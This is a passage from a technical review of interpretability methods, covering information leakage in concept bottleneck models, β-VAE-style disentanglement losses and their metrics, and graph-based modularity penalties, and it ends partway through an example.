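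Simple algebra explains the result. Many of these CBMs, including the label-free CBM, start from an embedding, which is the list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for a picture. Each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and each label's score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. If f(x) is the embedding and the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the two sets of weights, then

label scores = W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x)

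The two steps are equivalent to one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, a and b, only a matters for the label, and the scores for "hboxpfschan" and "jurisprudentes" are a + b and a − b. The label predictor can recover a exactly by adding the two scores and halving the result. Almost any other pair of names would also work.

Changing either score would change the answer, so these meaningless concepts are part of the computation. They satisfy Gao and colleagues' criterion for intrinsic interpretability, which doesn't depend on whether a label means anything.

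Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear layer into the encoder so that the two steps no longer collapse into one, and report that accuracy then depends on the concept list. This removes one route for leakage but leaves others open, since the yes-or-no answers about random planes were also non-linear. They also suggest rating a concept list before training by checking whether a few concepts stand out for each picture or the scores are spread evenly. That could filter out the Roman law concepts, although a model can still leak through well-chosen ones.

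Another control keeps the sensible concept names but scrambles their labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. In a set of bird photographs, this might give a crow all the attributes of a duck. The attributes keep their usual relations to one another but no longer carry information about the image or the species, so a model that stays accurate must be using other information. A second test replaces all of a normally trained model's concept scores with true values, or with averages for the label-free CBM. Accuracy falls if the model was relying on other information in the scores. The study's own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but the label-free CBM leaked strongly.

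The shuffled test is harsh because, when the concepts are useless, the optimiser can't reduce the label loss much except through leakage. The result therefore shows the leakage a design permits, and the same design might leak less when its concepts are good.

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) defines leakage as decisions that relevant information does not support. Its measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, would presumably give a worse score to a bird classifier that relied on "A Mohs hardness of 10". The paper reports that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets with only relevant concepts contributing to the decision. This is encouraging, but it is a narrower test than the entropy measures provide, because even a relevant concept's score can contain a hidden code like the one in the coin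 example.

### A penalty on information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to remove leakage during training. They penalise the amount of information that the concept scores retain about the input X. If Z is the network's internal representation just before the concepts, the optimiser tries to maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β × I(X; Ĉ)

In practice, the first two terms become close to the usual concept loss and label loss. The last term is the new penalty, and β sets its strength. The team derived two computable versions and added them to several existing kinds of CBM.

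On the bird task, the jointly trained soft CBM's species accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent, and its concept accuracy from 95.6 to 96.1 per cent. On photographs of everyday objects, label accuracy rose from 79.7 to as much as 86.0 per cent, close to an ordinary network's 86.6. On animal photographs, the penalty made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.3 percentage points to a gain of 0.3. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage and more reliable interventions.

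It is not obvious why the penalty should reduce leakage about the label, since it applies equally to all information about the input, and the rest of the objective still rewards information about the label. In the coin example, hiding the label in the concept score adds β bits to the penalty and improves the rest of the objective by at least 1 bit, so leaking improves the objective overall whenever β is below 1. The penalty is better suited to removing details unrelated to the label, such as the lighting in a photograph. The reported reduction may mean that the method works better in practice than this calculation suggests. However, higher accuracy alone is not evidence of less leakage, because leaked information about the label also raises accuracy.

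### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. The argument starts from the fact that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Labelling every image with every concept is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly if it can use only its named concepts. In symbols, a list is incomplete when

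I(Y; X | C) > 0

which means that the input still carries information about the label for someone who knows all the true concepts. An accurate model has to get that information from somewhere. If the named concepts don't contain it, the model must leak, whether through the concept scores or through a side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two requirements. The extra information must be sufficient, meaning it covers everything the input reveals about the label beyond the named concepts. Each concept must also be localised, meaning everything it contributes to predicting the label is in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. If a bird's wing colour were also encoded elsewhere in the model, the label predictor might still use that other copy after someone corrected the wing-colour unit.

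To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual loss:

total loss = label loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × intervention loss

The intervention loss is the error in the label when the label predictor runs a second time with every named concept set to its true value. Any other units keep their original values. Independent training also gives the label predictor the true concepts, but here the predictor receives the extra information alongside them and learns to combine the two. The second run adds only about 10 per cent to the training time of a concept embedding model.

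The intervention loss directly rewards sufficiency but has no term for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation emerges anyway because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. During the second run, the true wing colour is already in the wing-colour unit, so using it there is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else. The experiments are consistent with this hypothesis.

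The main experiment used the bird photographs with most of their concepts removed. Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes at random, which left 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM with 500 free, unlabelled units alongside the 22 named ones. The comparison model was an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, with the same 22 concepts and no free units.

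The hybrid model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly and the independent model 47.6 per cent. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with an AUC of 93.65 per cent for the hybrid model and 93.90 per cent for the independent one. Correcting concepts helped the hybrid model too, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the intervention loss, the same hybrid design had gained almost nothing from corrections.

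Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. Both have a linear label predictor, so their five units with the largest weights for each species can be compared. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of those five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which was not significantly different statistically. A hybrid model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Five units picked at random from the hybrid model's 522 would share about 0.05 with the independent model's five.

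The effect of the intervention loss on corrections also appeared on four more sets of images and concepts. One of them, a set of animal photographs with only 9 of its 85 attributes, also showed that it matters where the extra information is stored. Joint CBMs without free units have to store it in the concept scores. With the intervention loss, they were more accurate than independent CBMs before any corrections, but their accuracy dropped as corrections overwrote the scores.

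### What a successful correction shows

These experiments refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they do not show whether the hybrid model is as legible as the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that many claims about interpretability can't be tested because the term has no agreed definition. A more specific question is whether an explanation is faithful, complete enough for its purpose and valid on new inputs.

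The hybrid model does fairly well on faithfulness. Setting a named concept to its true value improves the answer, so the label predictor does use the named concepts, apparently in a sensible way. But a correction tests how the model responds to a value that a person supplies. A user who only reads the explanation sees the values the model computed, so a model can respond well to corrections and still be harder to read.

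Espinosa Zarlenga trained such a model, an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck. During training, the second run set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values. The finished network responded well to corrections, although nothing in its training had directly required those neurons to predict the concepts. The neurons did come to resemble the concepts, but their average AUC was 80.8 per cent, compared with 93.65 for the hybrid model. Someone who read them as concept predictions would be misled more often than with the hybrid model, even though correcting them works.

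The comparison of weights is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of the five largest weights omits the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 1, the 500 free units each have a weight of 0.05, and every activation lies between 0 and 1. The named concepts fill the top five places and can add at most 5 to a species' score, while the free units can add up to 25. In the actual hybrid model, the free units have no fixed scale, so large activations could also make up for small weights. The similar rankings show that the named concepts kept their relative importance, but not how much the decision depends on the free units.

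The answer on completeness is much clearer. The hybrid model's accuracy was almost 26 points higher than the independent model's, so on at least a quarter of all the test birds, the hybrid model was right and the independent model was wrong. The hybrid model's concept predictions were no better, so the difference must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, which an explanation in terms of those concepts leaves out. A successful correction shows that the model uses a named concept, but not that it uses nothing else.

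Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that the same is true of any CBM with an incomplete concept list, including one that doesn't leak. This reply conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's answer. Twenty-two concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can fully explain why a model that uses only those concepts gave its answer, even a wrong one. The independent CBM is close to being such a model, although its soft scores may still carry a little extra information. Its explanations are therefore nearly complete, but it is much less accurate.

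The better model therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and the chance to correct a wing colour is better off with the hybrid model. But if the bank adds 500 free units beside "income", "debts" and "years in job" in its loan model, an auditor checking for age discrimination would need to test those units separately, for example with Debot and Marra's score for side channels. Correcting an applicant's income may change the decision exactly as it should while the free units still pass on the applicant's age.

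Espinosa Zarlenga leaves aside the concern that a leaky model may learn shortcuts that fail on new data, because all neural networks share this problem. But a bottleneck can reduce it, as it did when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds. Free units give a model another way to use the background, and the intervention loss does not discourage this if the background helps to predict the species in training.

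### When people correct only some of the concepts

Correcting a concept can put the model into an unfamiliar state, because the named concept changes while the free units stay the same, and that combination may never have occurred in training. The intervention loss prepares the label predictor for cases where someone has corrected every concept, but a radiologist with a few minutes will correct two or three.

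In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examine the effects of correcting only some of a model's concepts. The team includes Espinosa Zarlenga as well as Christopher Banerji, who helped to develop the concepts-task and interconcept measures. They prove that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee safe corrections. Even if a model satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency, correcting a concept can increase its average error by any amount. The theorem uses squared error, which has no upper limit, and shows only that such cases exist, so the team also measured how often corrections do harm.

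An accurate correction could make an answer worse. Suppose a knee model adds one grade of severity for a bone spur. The encoder misses a spur, but a free unit responds to the same shadow on the X-ray and adds a grade, so the answer is right. When a radiologist marks the spur as present, the model adds a second grade for it, and the answer is now one grade too high.

Correcting a model can also do harm when there is no leakage. Suppose the model misses a real spur and wrongly reports a narrowed joint, each worth one grade. The two errors cancel out, so the final grade is right. Correcting only the spur makes the grade too high, and correcting the joint as well makes it right again. Whether a correction helps or harms therefore doesn't prove whether a model leaks.

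For the bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average loss over the test images. Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With it, the same corrections reduced the average loss by 0.0019.

In 91.2 per cent of the correction orders, though, the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. That figure includes any increase in average loss, however small, at any step, so it overstates the problem's severity. The largest increase along each order averaged 0.0054, which is small in absolute terms but nearly three times the benefit of correcting everything. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of the information needed for the task, which is the situation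 benign leakage is supposed to handle.

The team's remedy is another penalty. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct, then correct one more, and penalise the model if the loss rises:

penalty = max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The penalty can change the label predictor and the free units. The team blocks it from changing the concept predictions directly, because the optimiser might otherwise lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate. Together, the penalty and the intervention loss reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent and the average largest increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in a hybrid model trained without either term, with a mean squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.141.

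All these corrections came in random order. A radiologist would more likely start with the concepts that look most doubtful, and Verghese and colleagues leave to future work the question of how often corrections chosen that way make the answer worse.

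## Disentanglement losses and the factors they separate

A CBM can only learn concepts that somebody has listed and labelled. Researchers designed disentanglement losses to avoid that work, hoping that a network trained only on images would discover the factors behind them.

### The β-VAE loss

Most of these losses start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latents, and then redraws the image from them. The encoder doesn't produce the latents directly. For each one it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws a random value from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with that mean and spread. The decoder turns these values back into an image. Training maximises

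reconstruction score − β × KL term

The reconstruction score rises as the redrawn image gets closer to the original. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each latent it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the KL term is zero, but the latent is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 is far more precise, and its KL term is about 2.3. The KL term therefore acts as a penalty on information. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger β, which increases the penalty.

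Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, reasoned that a heavier penalty, set by a larger β, would force the network to find an efficient code. The images came partly from independent factors, and the penalty pushes the latents toward a standard bell curve in which they are independent, so they expected an efficient code to give each factor its own latent. On photographs of celebrities, with β at 250, separate latents controlled the angle of the head, the expression and the hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, turning the head also changed the expression, the glasses and the apparent gender. On images of chairs, the β-VAE also learned a latent for leg style, which nobody had labelled. A larger β makes reconstruction poorer because, as *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains, it lets less information through the latents.

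Two variants try to reduce that loss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over all images, is the sum of three parts:

information about the image + total correlation + each latent's own mismatch with the standard bell curve

Total correlation measures how strongly the latents depend on one another, and is zero when they are independent. A larger β penalises all three parts of the β-VAE's KL term, including the information the decoder uses to reconstruct the image. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE raises the penalty only on total correlation. They report a better trade-off than β-VAE between separating the factors and modelling the images. FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), adds an equivalent penalty but estimates it with a second network.

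The designers of these methods knew that independence was only a proxy for disentanglement. *Disentangling by Factorising* calls low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for meaningful disentangling, and Higgins and colleagues pointed out that independent latents need not correspond to the factors.

### Why the images cannot settle the matter

Imagine images of a disc that differ only in its horizontal position, z₁, and its size, z₂. Both follow the standard Gaussian and are independent of each other. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

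u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₁ and u₂ each still have a mean of 0, and a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is 0. Gaussian quantities mixed in this way are independent when their covariance is 0, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

For any decoder that draws the disc from z₁ and z₂, a second decoder can take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation, and then do exactly what the first does. The two decoders produce the same images equally often, so we can't tell which is right from any number of images. Total correlation is zero in both cases, so penalising it doesn't help. Only the first decoder is easy to read, because in the second, raising u₁ by 1 moves the disc 0.71 units to the right and also makes it 0.71 units smaller.

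*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem affects any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, even when rotating them changes their distribution. With uniform factors, for instance, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate them, and convert the results back to uniform quantities. There are infinitely many such versions in which every latent depends on every factor, and all of them fit the same images. A method that finds the readable version without labels must therefore rely on a further assumption about the data, known as an inductive bias.

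Rotating the two latents loses no information, and a person could still accurately describe what they encode together. The rotation only makes them harder to read, but the disentanglement loss is meant to make them easy to read.

### Twelve thousand models

To test the methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, such as a network's starting weights. They then scored the models with six disentanglement metrics.

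On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the other 41 per cent. Runs with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good setting. The team fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

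Developers cannot easily recognise a good run, because all six metrics require knowledge of the true factors. Quantities that can be measured without them, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. Choosing settings based on other data helped little. The team picked the setting that scored best on one set of images and one metric, then compared it with a model chosen at random. On the same images and metric, with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on different images, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the metric also changed. A developer who has enough labels to choose between models could use them in training instead, as a CBM does.

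Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation between the sampled latents, as their formulas specify. But researchers usually read the means, before the encoder adds noise, and the total correlation between the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. Noise can hide a dependence between latents. Suppose two latents have identical means, which vary across images with a variance of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.1, although the means are perfectly correlated.

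### How two metrics can disagree

Disentanglement has no agreed definition, and different metrics reward different things. The mutual information gap, or MIG, which Chen and colleagues proposed, looks at each factor in turn and compares the two latents that reveal most about it:

MIG = average over factors of [ (highest information − second-highest information) ÷ H(factor) ]

Dividing by H(factor), the uncertainty about the factor, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The 45-degree rotation scores zero because both latents carry the same amount of information about each factor.

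Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score the disentanglement of each latent. In their approach, known as DCI, a separate model learns to predict the factors from the latents, and they measure how important each latent is for predicting each factor. A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average weighted by each latent's importance.

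As an example, suppose images of a disc vary in two independent factors, position (left or right) and size (small or large), with both values of each factor equally likely.

| What the latents encode | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for position, one for size | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical latents for position, one for size | 0.5 | 1 |
| One latent with four values for both factors, one latent of pure noise | 1 | 0 |

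In the second row, two latents encode position equally well, so there is no gap between them, but each latent still encodes only one factor. In the third, one latent encodes both factors and no other latent encodes either, so MIG is perfect even though the latent mixes them. DCI also includes a completeness score, which would penalise the duplicate in the second row.

Such extreme cases seem to be uncommon among trained models. In the study of 12,000 models, MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked models similarly. Five of the six metrics in the study were strongly correlated on dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mildly on the other image sets. The sixth, Modularity, checks whether each latent depends on at most one factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, warns that the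 metrics don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. Researchers still use these metrics. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for robots, reports MIG, DCI and Modularity for seven components of a robot's movement.

### Why the losses sometimes work

β-VAEs can find the readable axes, which is puzzling if neither the images nor the penalty favours them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to a simplification in the encoder. VAEs add noise to each latent separately, mostly for convenience. The network can therefore make the noise larger or smaller only along an axis, so the direction of the axes matters.

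Their example is a decoder that computes three pixels from two latents:

pixels = (4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂)

Noise in z₁ disturbs the pixels much more than noise in z₂. The average squared error from the noise is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂², because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The KL term penalizes removing the noise. In a simplified version of the problem, it fixes the product σ₁σ₂, which we can set to 1. The error is then lowest when z₁ has little noise and z₂ has a lot, at 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, noise in either latent disturbs the pixels by a similar amount. The error becomes 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and its minimum is about 52.4. The rotated version would be just as accurate without noise, but noise gives it more than twice the error of the original, so training moves away from it.

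Training therefore tends to line the latents up with the directions in which the images vary most, which are also the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. These directions need not match the factors. In this example, the error is lowest, at about 23.2, when the axes are rotated roughly 5 degrees from z₁ and z₂, because the two latents' effects on the pixels overlap slightly. If two factors changed the pixels by equal amounts and without overlap, every rotation would give the same error, and the noise would not favour the readable one.

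Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder's noise point in any direction. On dSprites, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a KL term.

The β-VAE's success at separating factors thus depends on the images. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) showed that small changes to the images can remove it. They trained a β-VAE several times on the same images and kept the most and the least disentangled runs. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image that left the factors unchanged but made the entangled code better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse.

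On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.06. With random noise of the same strength, the β-VAE scored 0.66. SlowVAE, which has a theoretical guarantee based on how factors change over time, still fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Permutation contrastive learning, which also uses time but is not a VAE, went from 0.44 to 0.47. The contrast was less clear on dSprites, where random noise also lowered the β-VAE's score, from 0.23 to 0.14.

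Zietlow and colleagues designed the pattern to cause this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary photographs would cause it. They leave open whether real images have the structure that helped on the benchmarks. A developer without labels would have trouble finding out, since the reconstructions can look equally good with or without that structure.

### What people can do with the latents

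None of these metrics involves a person. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a slider for each latent and asked them to turn one image into another. Participants succeeded when the two images agreed closely enough, and could skip a target after 30 seconds of trying. Fifteen people recruited online used each of three models of dSprites, including one whose sliders controlled the true factors:

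| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.14 | 15% |
| VAE | 0.09 | 0.40 | 51% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |

The three models rank in the same order by the metrics as by the participants' results, which is good evidence that the metrics measure something relevant to legibility. But the metrics are a poor guide to the size of the differences. The VAE's MIG score is barely better than the plain autoencoder's, yet people reached more than three times as many targets with the VAE.

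In a separate session, one participant said that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally. Horizontal and vertical shifts change an image by about the same amount, so the noise may not have favoured horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones. The participant worked out what the sliders did, but found them confusing and had to experiment more.

Ross and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. Participants reached 38 per cent of targets with a plain autoencoder, 40 per cent with a VAE, 62 per cent with a β-TCVAE and 73 per cent with a version also trained on digit labels. The clearest difference was between the plain autoencoder and the version trained on labels. The team excluded participants who failed on every digit. This removed more people who used the hardest models, which probably made the gaps look smaller.

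A simpler test, in which participants saw example images and guessed whether one latent was low, medium or high, gave misleading results. On graphs that combined a straight line with a wave, they were right 81 per cent of the time for the plain autoencoder but only 65 per cent for the true factors. Interviews suggested that people matched pictures without working out what the latent meant. Having participants move all the sliders together avoids this, but would overwhelm them if there were hundreds of latents.

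### Assumptions that single out the factors

Much of the recent theory concerns what further information or assumptions a method needs for the factors to be identifiable. Factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data must recover the same ones, apart from harmless differences. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) defines two versions. Strong identifiability allows the latents to be only reordered, rescaled and shifted, whereas weak identifiability allows any linear mixture of them. The 45-degree rotation is such a mixture, so weak identifiability doesn't ensure readable latents.

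A little supervision can be enough for the strong kind. Suppose we know that two images of the disc share one factor, but not which factor or what its value is. If they share the size, only z₂ stays the same, while u₁ and u₂ both change. A method that looks for latents that stay constant across such pairs can therefore reject the rotation. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) applies this principle to recordings that share all their factors and differ only in their starting conditions. It reports that the factors are then identifiable up to the order and sign of the latents.

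Interventions on the factors themselves also help, but the proofs need strong assumptions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) lists six assumptions behind earlier results, including that each intervention affects exactly one factor and that the number of factors is known. When it weakens four of the six, it proves only that groups of factors are separate from one another. If position and size fell into the same group, the disc's latents could still mix them.

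Other proofs restrict how the factors can act on the data, without using labels, pairs or interventions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, derive identifiability from how the factors affect the data, even when the factors are statistically related. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the factors change the data in orthogonal directions, which VAE noise happens to favour, and that every combination of factor values is possible. The second assumption can rule out a rotation that the first allows. For example, if position and size each range from −1 to 1, their possible pairs fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates u₁ and u₂ cannot take every combination of values, because u₂ has only one possible value when u₁ is at its maximum.

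These results are compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem because they apply only to data that meet the extra conditions. Photographs often don't meet them. For example, a collection of portraits is unlikely to include every combination of age and facial hair, because toddlers don't have beards.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

Checking whether a network has found the true factors is hard even when those factors are known. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial encoders with known faults and scored them with the usual metrics. One of these, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with a different latent and averages the correlations. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors got a perfect MCC, because the metric counts only factors paired with a latent. MCC also came close to 1 for latents that mixed the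 factors when the factors were strongly correlated, since almost any mixture then tracks every factor. Latents of random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as examples.

DCI disentanglement has a different weakness. For one kind of mixed code, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. A third measure, R², was more robust. It measures how well a weighted sum of the latents predicts each factor. But a weighted sum can undo a rotation, so the disc's unreadable latents get a perfect R². A high R² therefore shows that the information is present, but not that a person can read it from one latent at a time.

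Joshi and colleagues constructed these encoders instead of training them, so we can't infer from their results how many published scores are wrong. They recommend reporting the scores of random latents on the same data, which would at least expose the problem with noise.

They also point out that there may be no single correct list of factors. In an electrical circuit, current and resistance determine voltage, so a network that leaves out voltage loses no information. None of the metrics they tested reliably accounts for this. Whether voltage should have its own latent depends on what the user wants to know.

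The true factors are usually unavailable outside artificial datasets. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that doesn't need them, but describes it as only a non-causal proxy. A developer with unlabelled portraits could use the score to estimate how well the latents are separated. The developer would still need some labelled portraits, or people to vary a latent and describe what changes, to find out whether it stands for age.

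## Modularity penalties and whether the modules do separate jobs

Modularity penalties are meant to divide a network into groups of neurons, called modules, that a person could study one at a time. They work on a larger scale than disentanglement losses, which act on single latents.

A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if each group does its own job. The weights are enough to check structural modularity, but functional modularity depends on what the neurons compute from real inputs.

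A network can be divided into separate modules that all do the same job. Suppose the bank's model calculates income minus debts using two groups of neurons that have no connections to each other, and each group receives the whole application form. One group could handle income and the other debts. Or each group could calculate half of the difference between income and debts, and the last layer would add the two halves together. The groups are equally separate in both cases, but in the second they do the same job, and removing either one affects how the model counts both income and debts.

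Most modularity penalties act on structure, because an optimiser can calculate it directly from the weights. Structure is therefore a proxy for function.

### Penalising graph cuts

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph, in which each neuron is a point and each connection is a line as thick as the absolute value of its weight. A network is clusterable if one can divide the points into groups without cutting much thickness. They score a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

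n-cut = sum over groups of [ weight leaving the group ÷ total weight attached to its neurons ]

A connection inside a group counts twice in that group's total, once for each neuron it joins. Suppose two groups each have internal connections with a combined weight of 4, and the connections between the groups have a combined weight of 2. The connections between the groups then make up 2 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.2 of each group's total, and adding the two shares gives an n-cut of 0.4. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly divided.

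Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes far too long in a large network. Filan and colleagues instead penalise a related quantity that they can compute without finding a division. They arrange the weights into a matrix called the normalised Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues. The graph has one completely separate piece for each eigenvalue equal to zero, and an eigenvalue close to zero means that the graph nearly splits into another piece.

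Take two neurons that feed two others. Each has a connection of weight 1 to its own partner and a connection of weight w to the other's partner. For w up to 1, the second-smallest eigenvalue is

2w ÷ (1 + w)

The eigenvalue is 1 when w = 1, about 0.18 when w = 0.1, and 0 when the cross-connections are gone. An optimiser that lowers it therefore weakens the cross-connections. Filan and colleagues add the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, with λ = 0.1. They also rescale the weights leading into each neuron to a standard size, so the optimiser can't alter the graph just by shrinking a neuron's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones.

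The eigenvalues were slow to compute, so the team tested the penalty on a small network, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, that recognised handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, and measured each one before and after pruning away most of its weights. A network with few connections can divide fairly cleanly by chance, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut again. These are the averages for a division into 12 groups:

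| Network | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalised | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Penalised, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but randomly rearranging the same weights lowered it further. The penalty changed the sizes of the weights without arranging them into good groups. With pruning, seven of the ten penalised networks divided more cleanly than all 50 of their shuffled versions, compared with four of the ten ordinary networks. Accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points, and the groups were still far from separate. On average, 46 per cent of a group's weight left the group (the n-cut divided by 12).

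A method that needs less computation worked better on simple networks. Before training, the team randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then weakened the connections between neurons with different tags and strengthened the rest. In a network with four layers of 256 neurons, the n-cut after training and pruning was 5.75, compared with 9.20 after shuffling, and accuracy did not fall. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Because the starting groups were random, the result also shows that a network's structure can have little to do with its task.

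All of these scores use only the weights, but the team also looked for indirect signs of function. If different groups handled different kinds of input, a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines should divide more cleanly than a network trained on either alone. It did not, as its n-cut was 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. In another test, though, networks that had to add two digits shown side by side divided more cleanly, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks shown two examples of the same digit. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, measures specialisation as well as clusterability.

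### Charging for long connections

In an ordinary network, the order of the neurons within a layer makes no difference. In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, so it helps to keep neurons that communicate close together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this with a method they call Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They give every neuron a position on a plane and minimise

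task loss + λ × sum over connections of (length × |weight|)

with a similar charge for the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. In one set of experiments, each layer was 2 units wide and the layers were 0.1 apart. A connection straight to the next layer had a length of 0.1, and one that also crossed the full width had a length of 2.1, so the same weight cost 21 times as much.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave an important neuron far from the neurons it is connected to. So every 200 training steps, the method takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each one with the others in its layer. A swap moves a neuron with all its connections, so the network's output stays the same. The method keeps the swap that lowers the connection cost the most.

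Liu and colleagues first trained small networks to compute formulas. One network had to calculate two outputs from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

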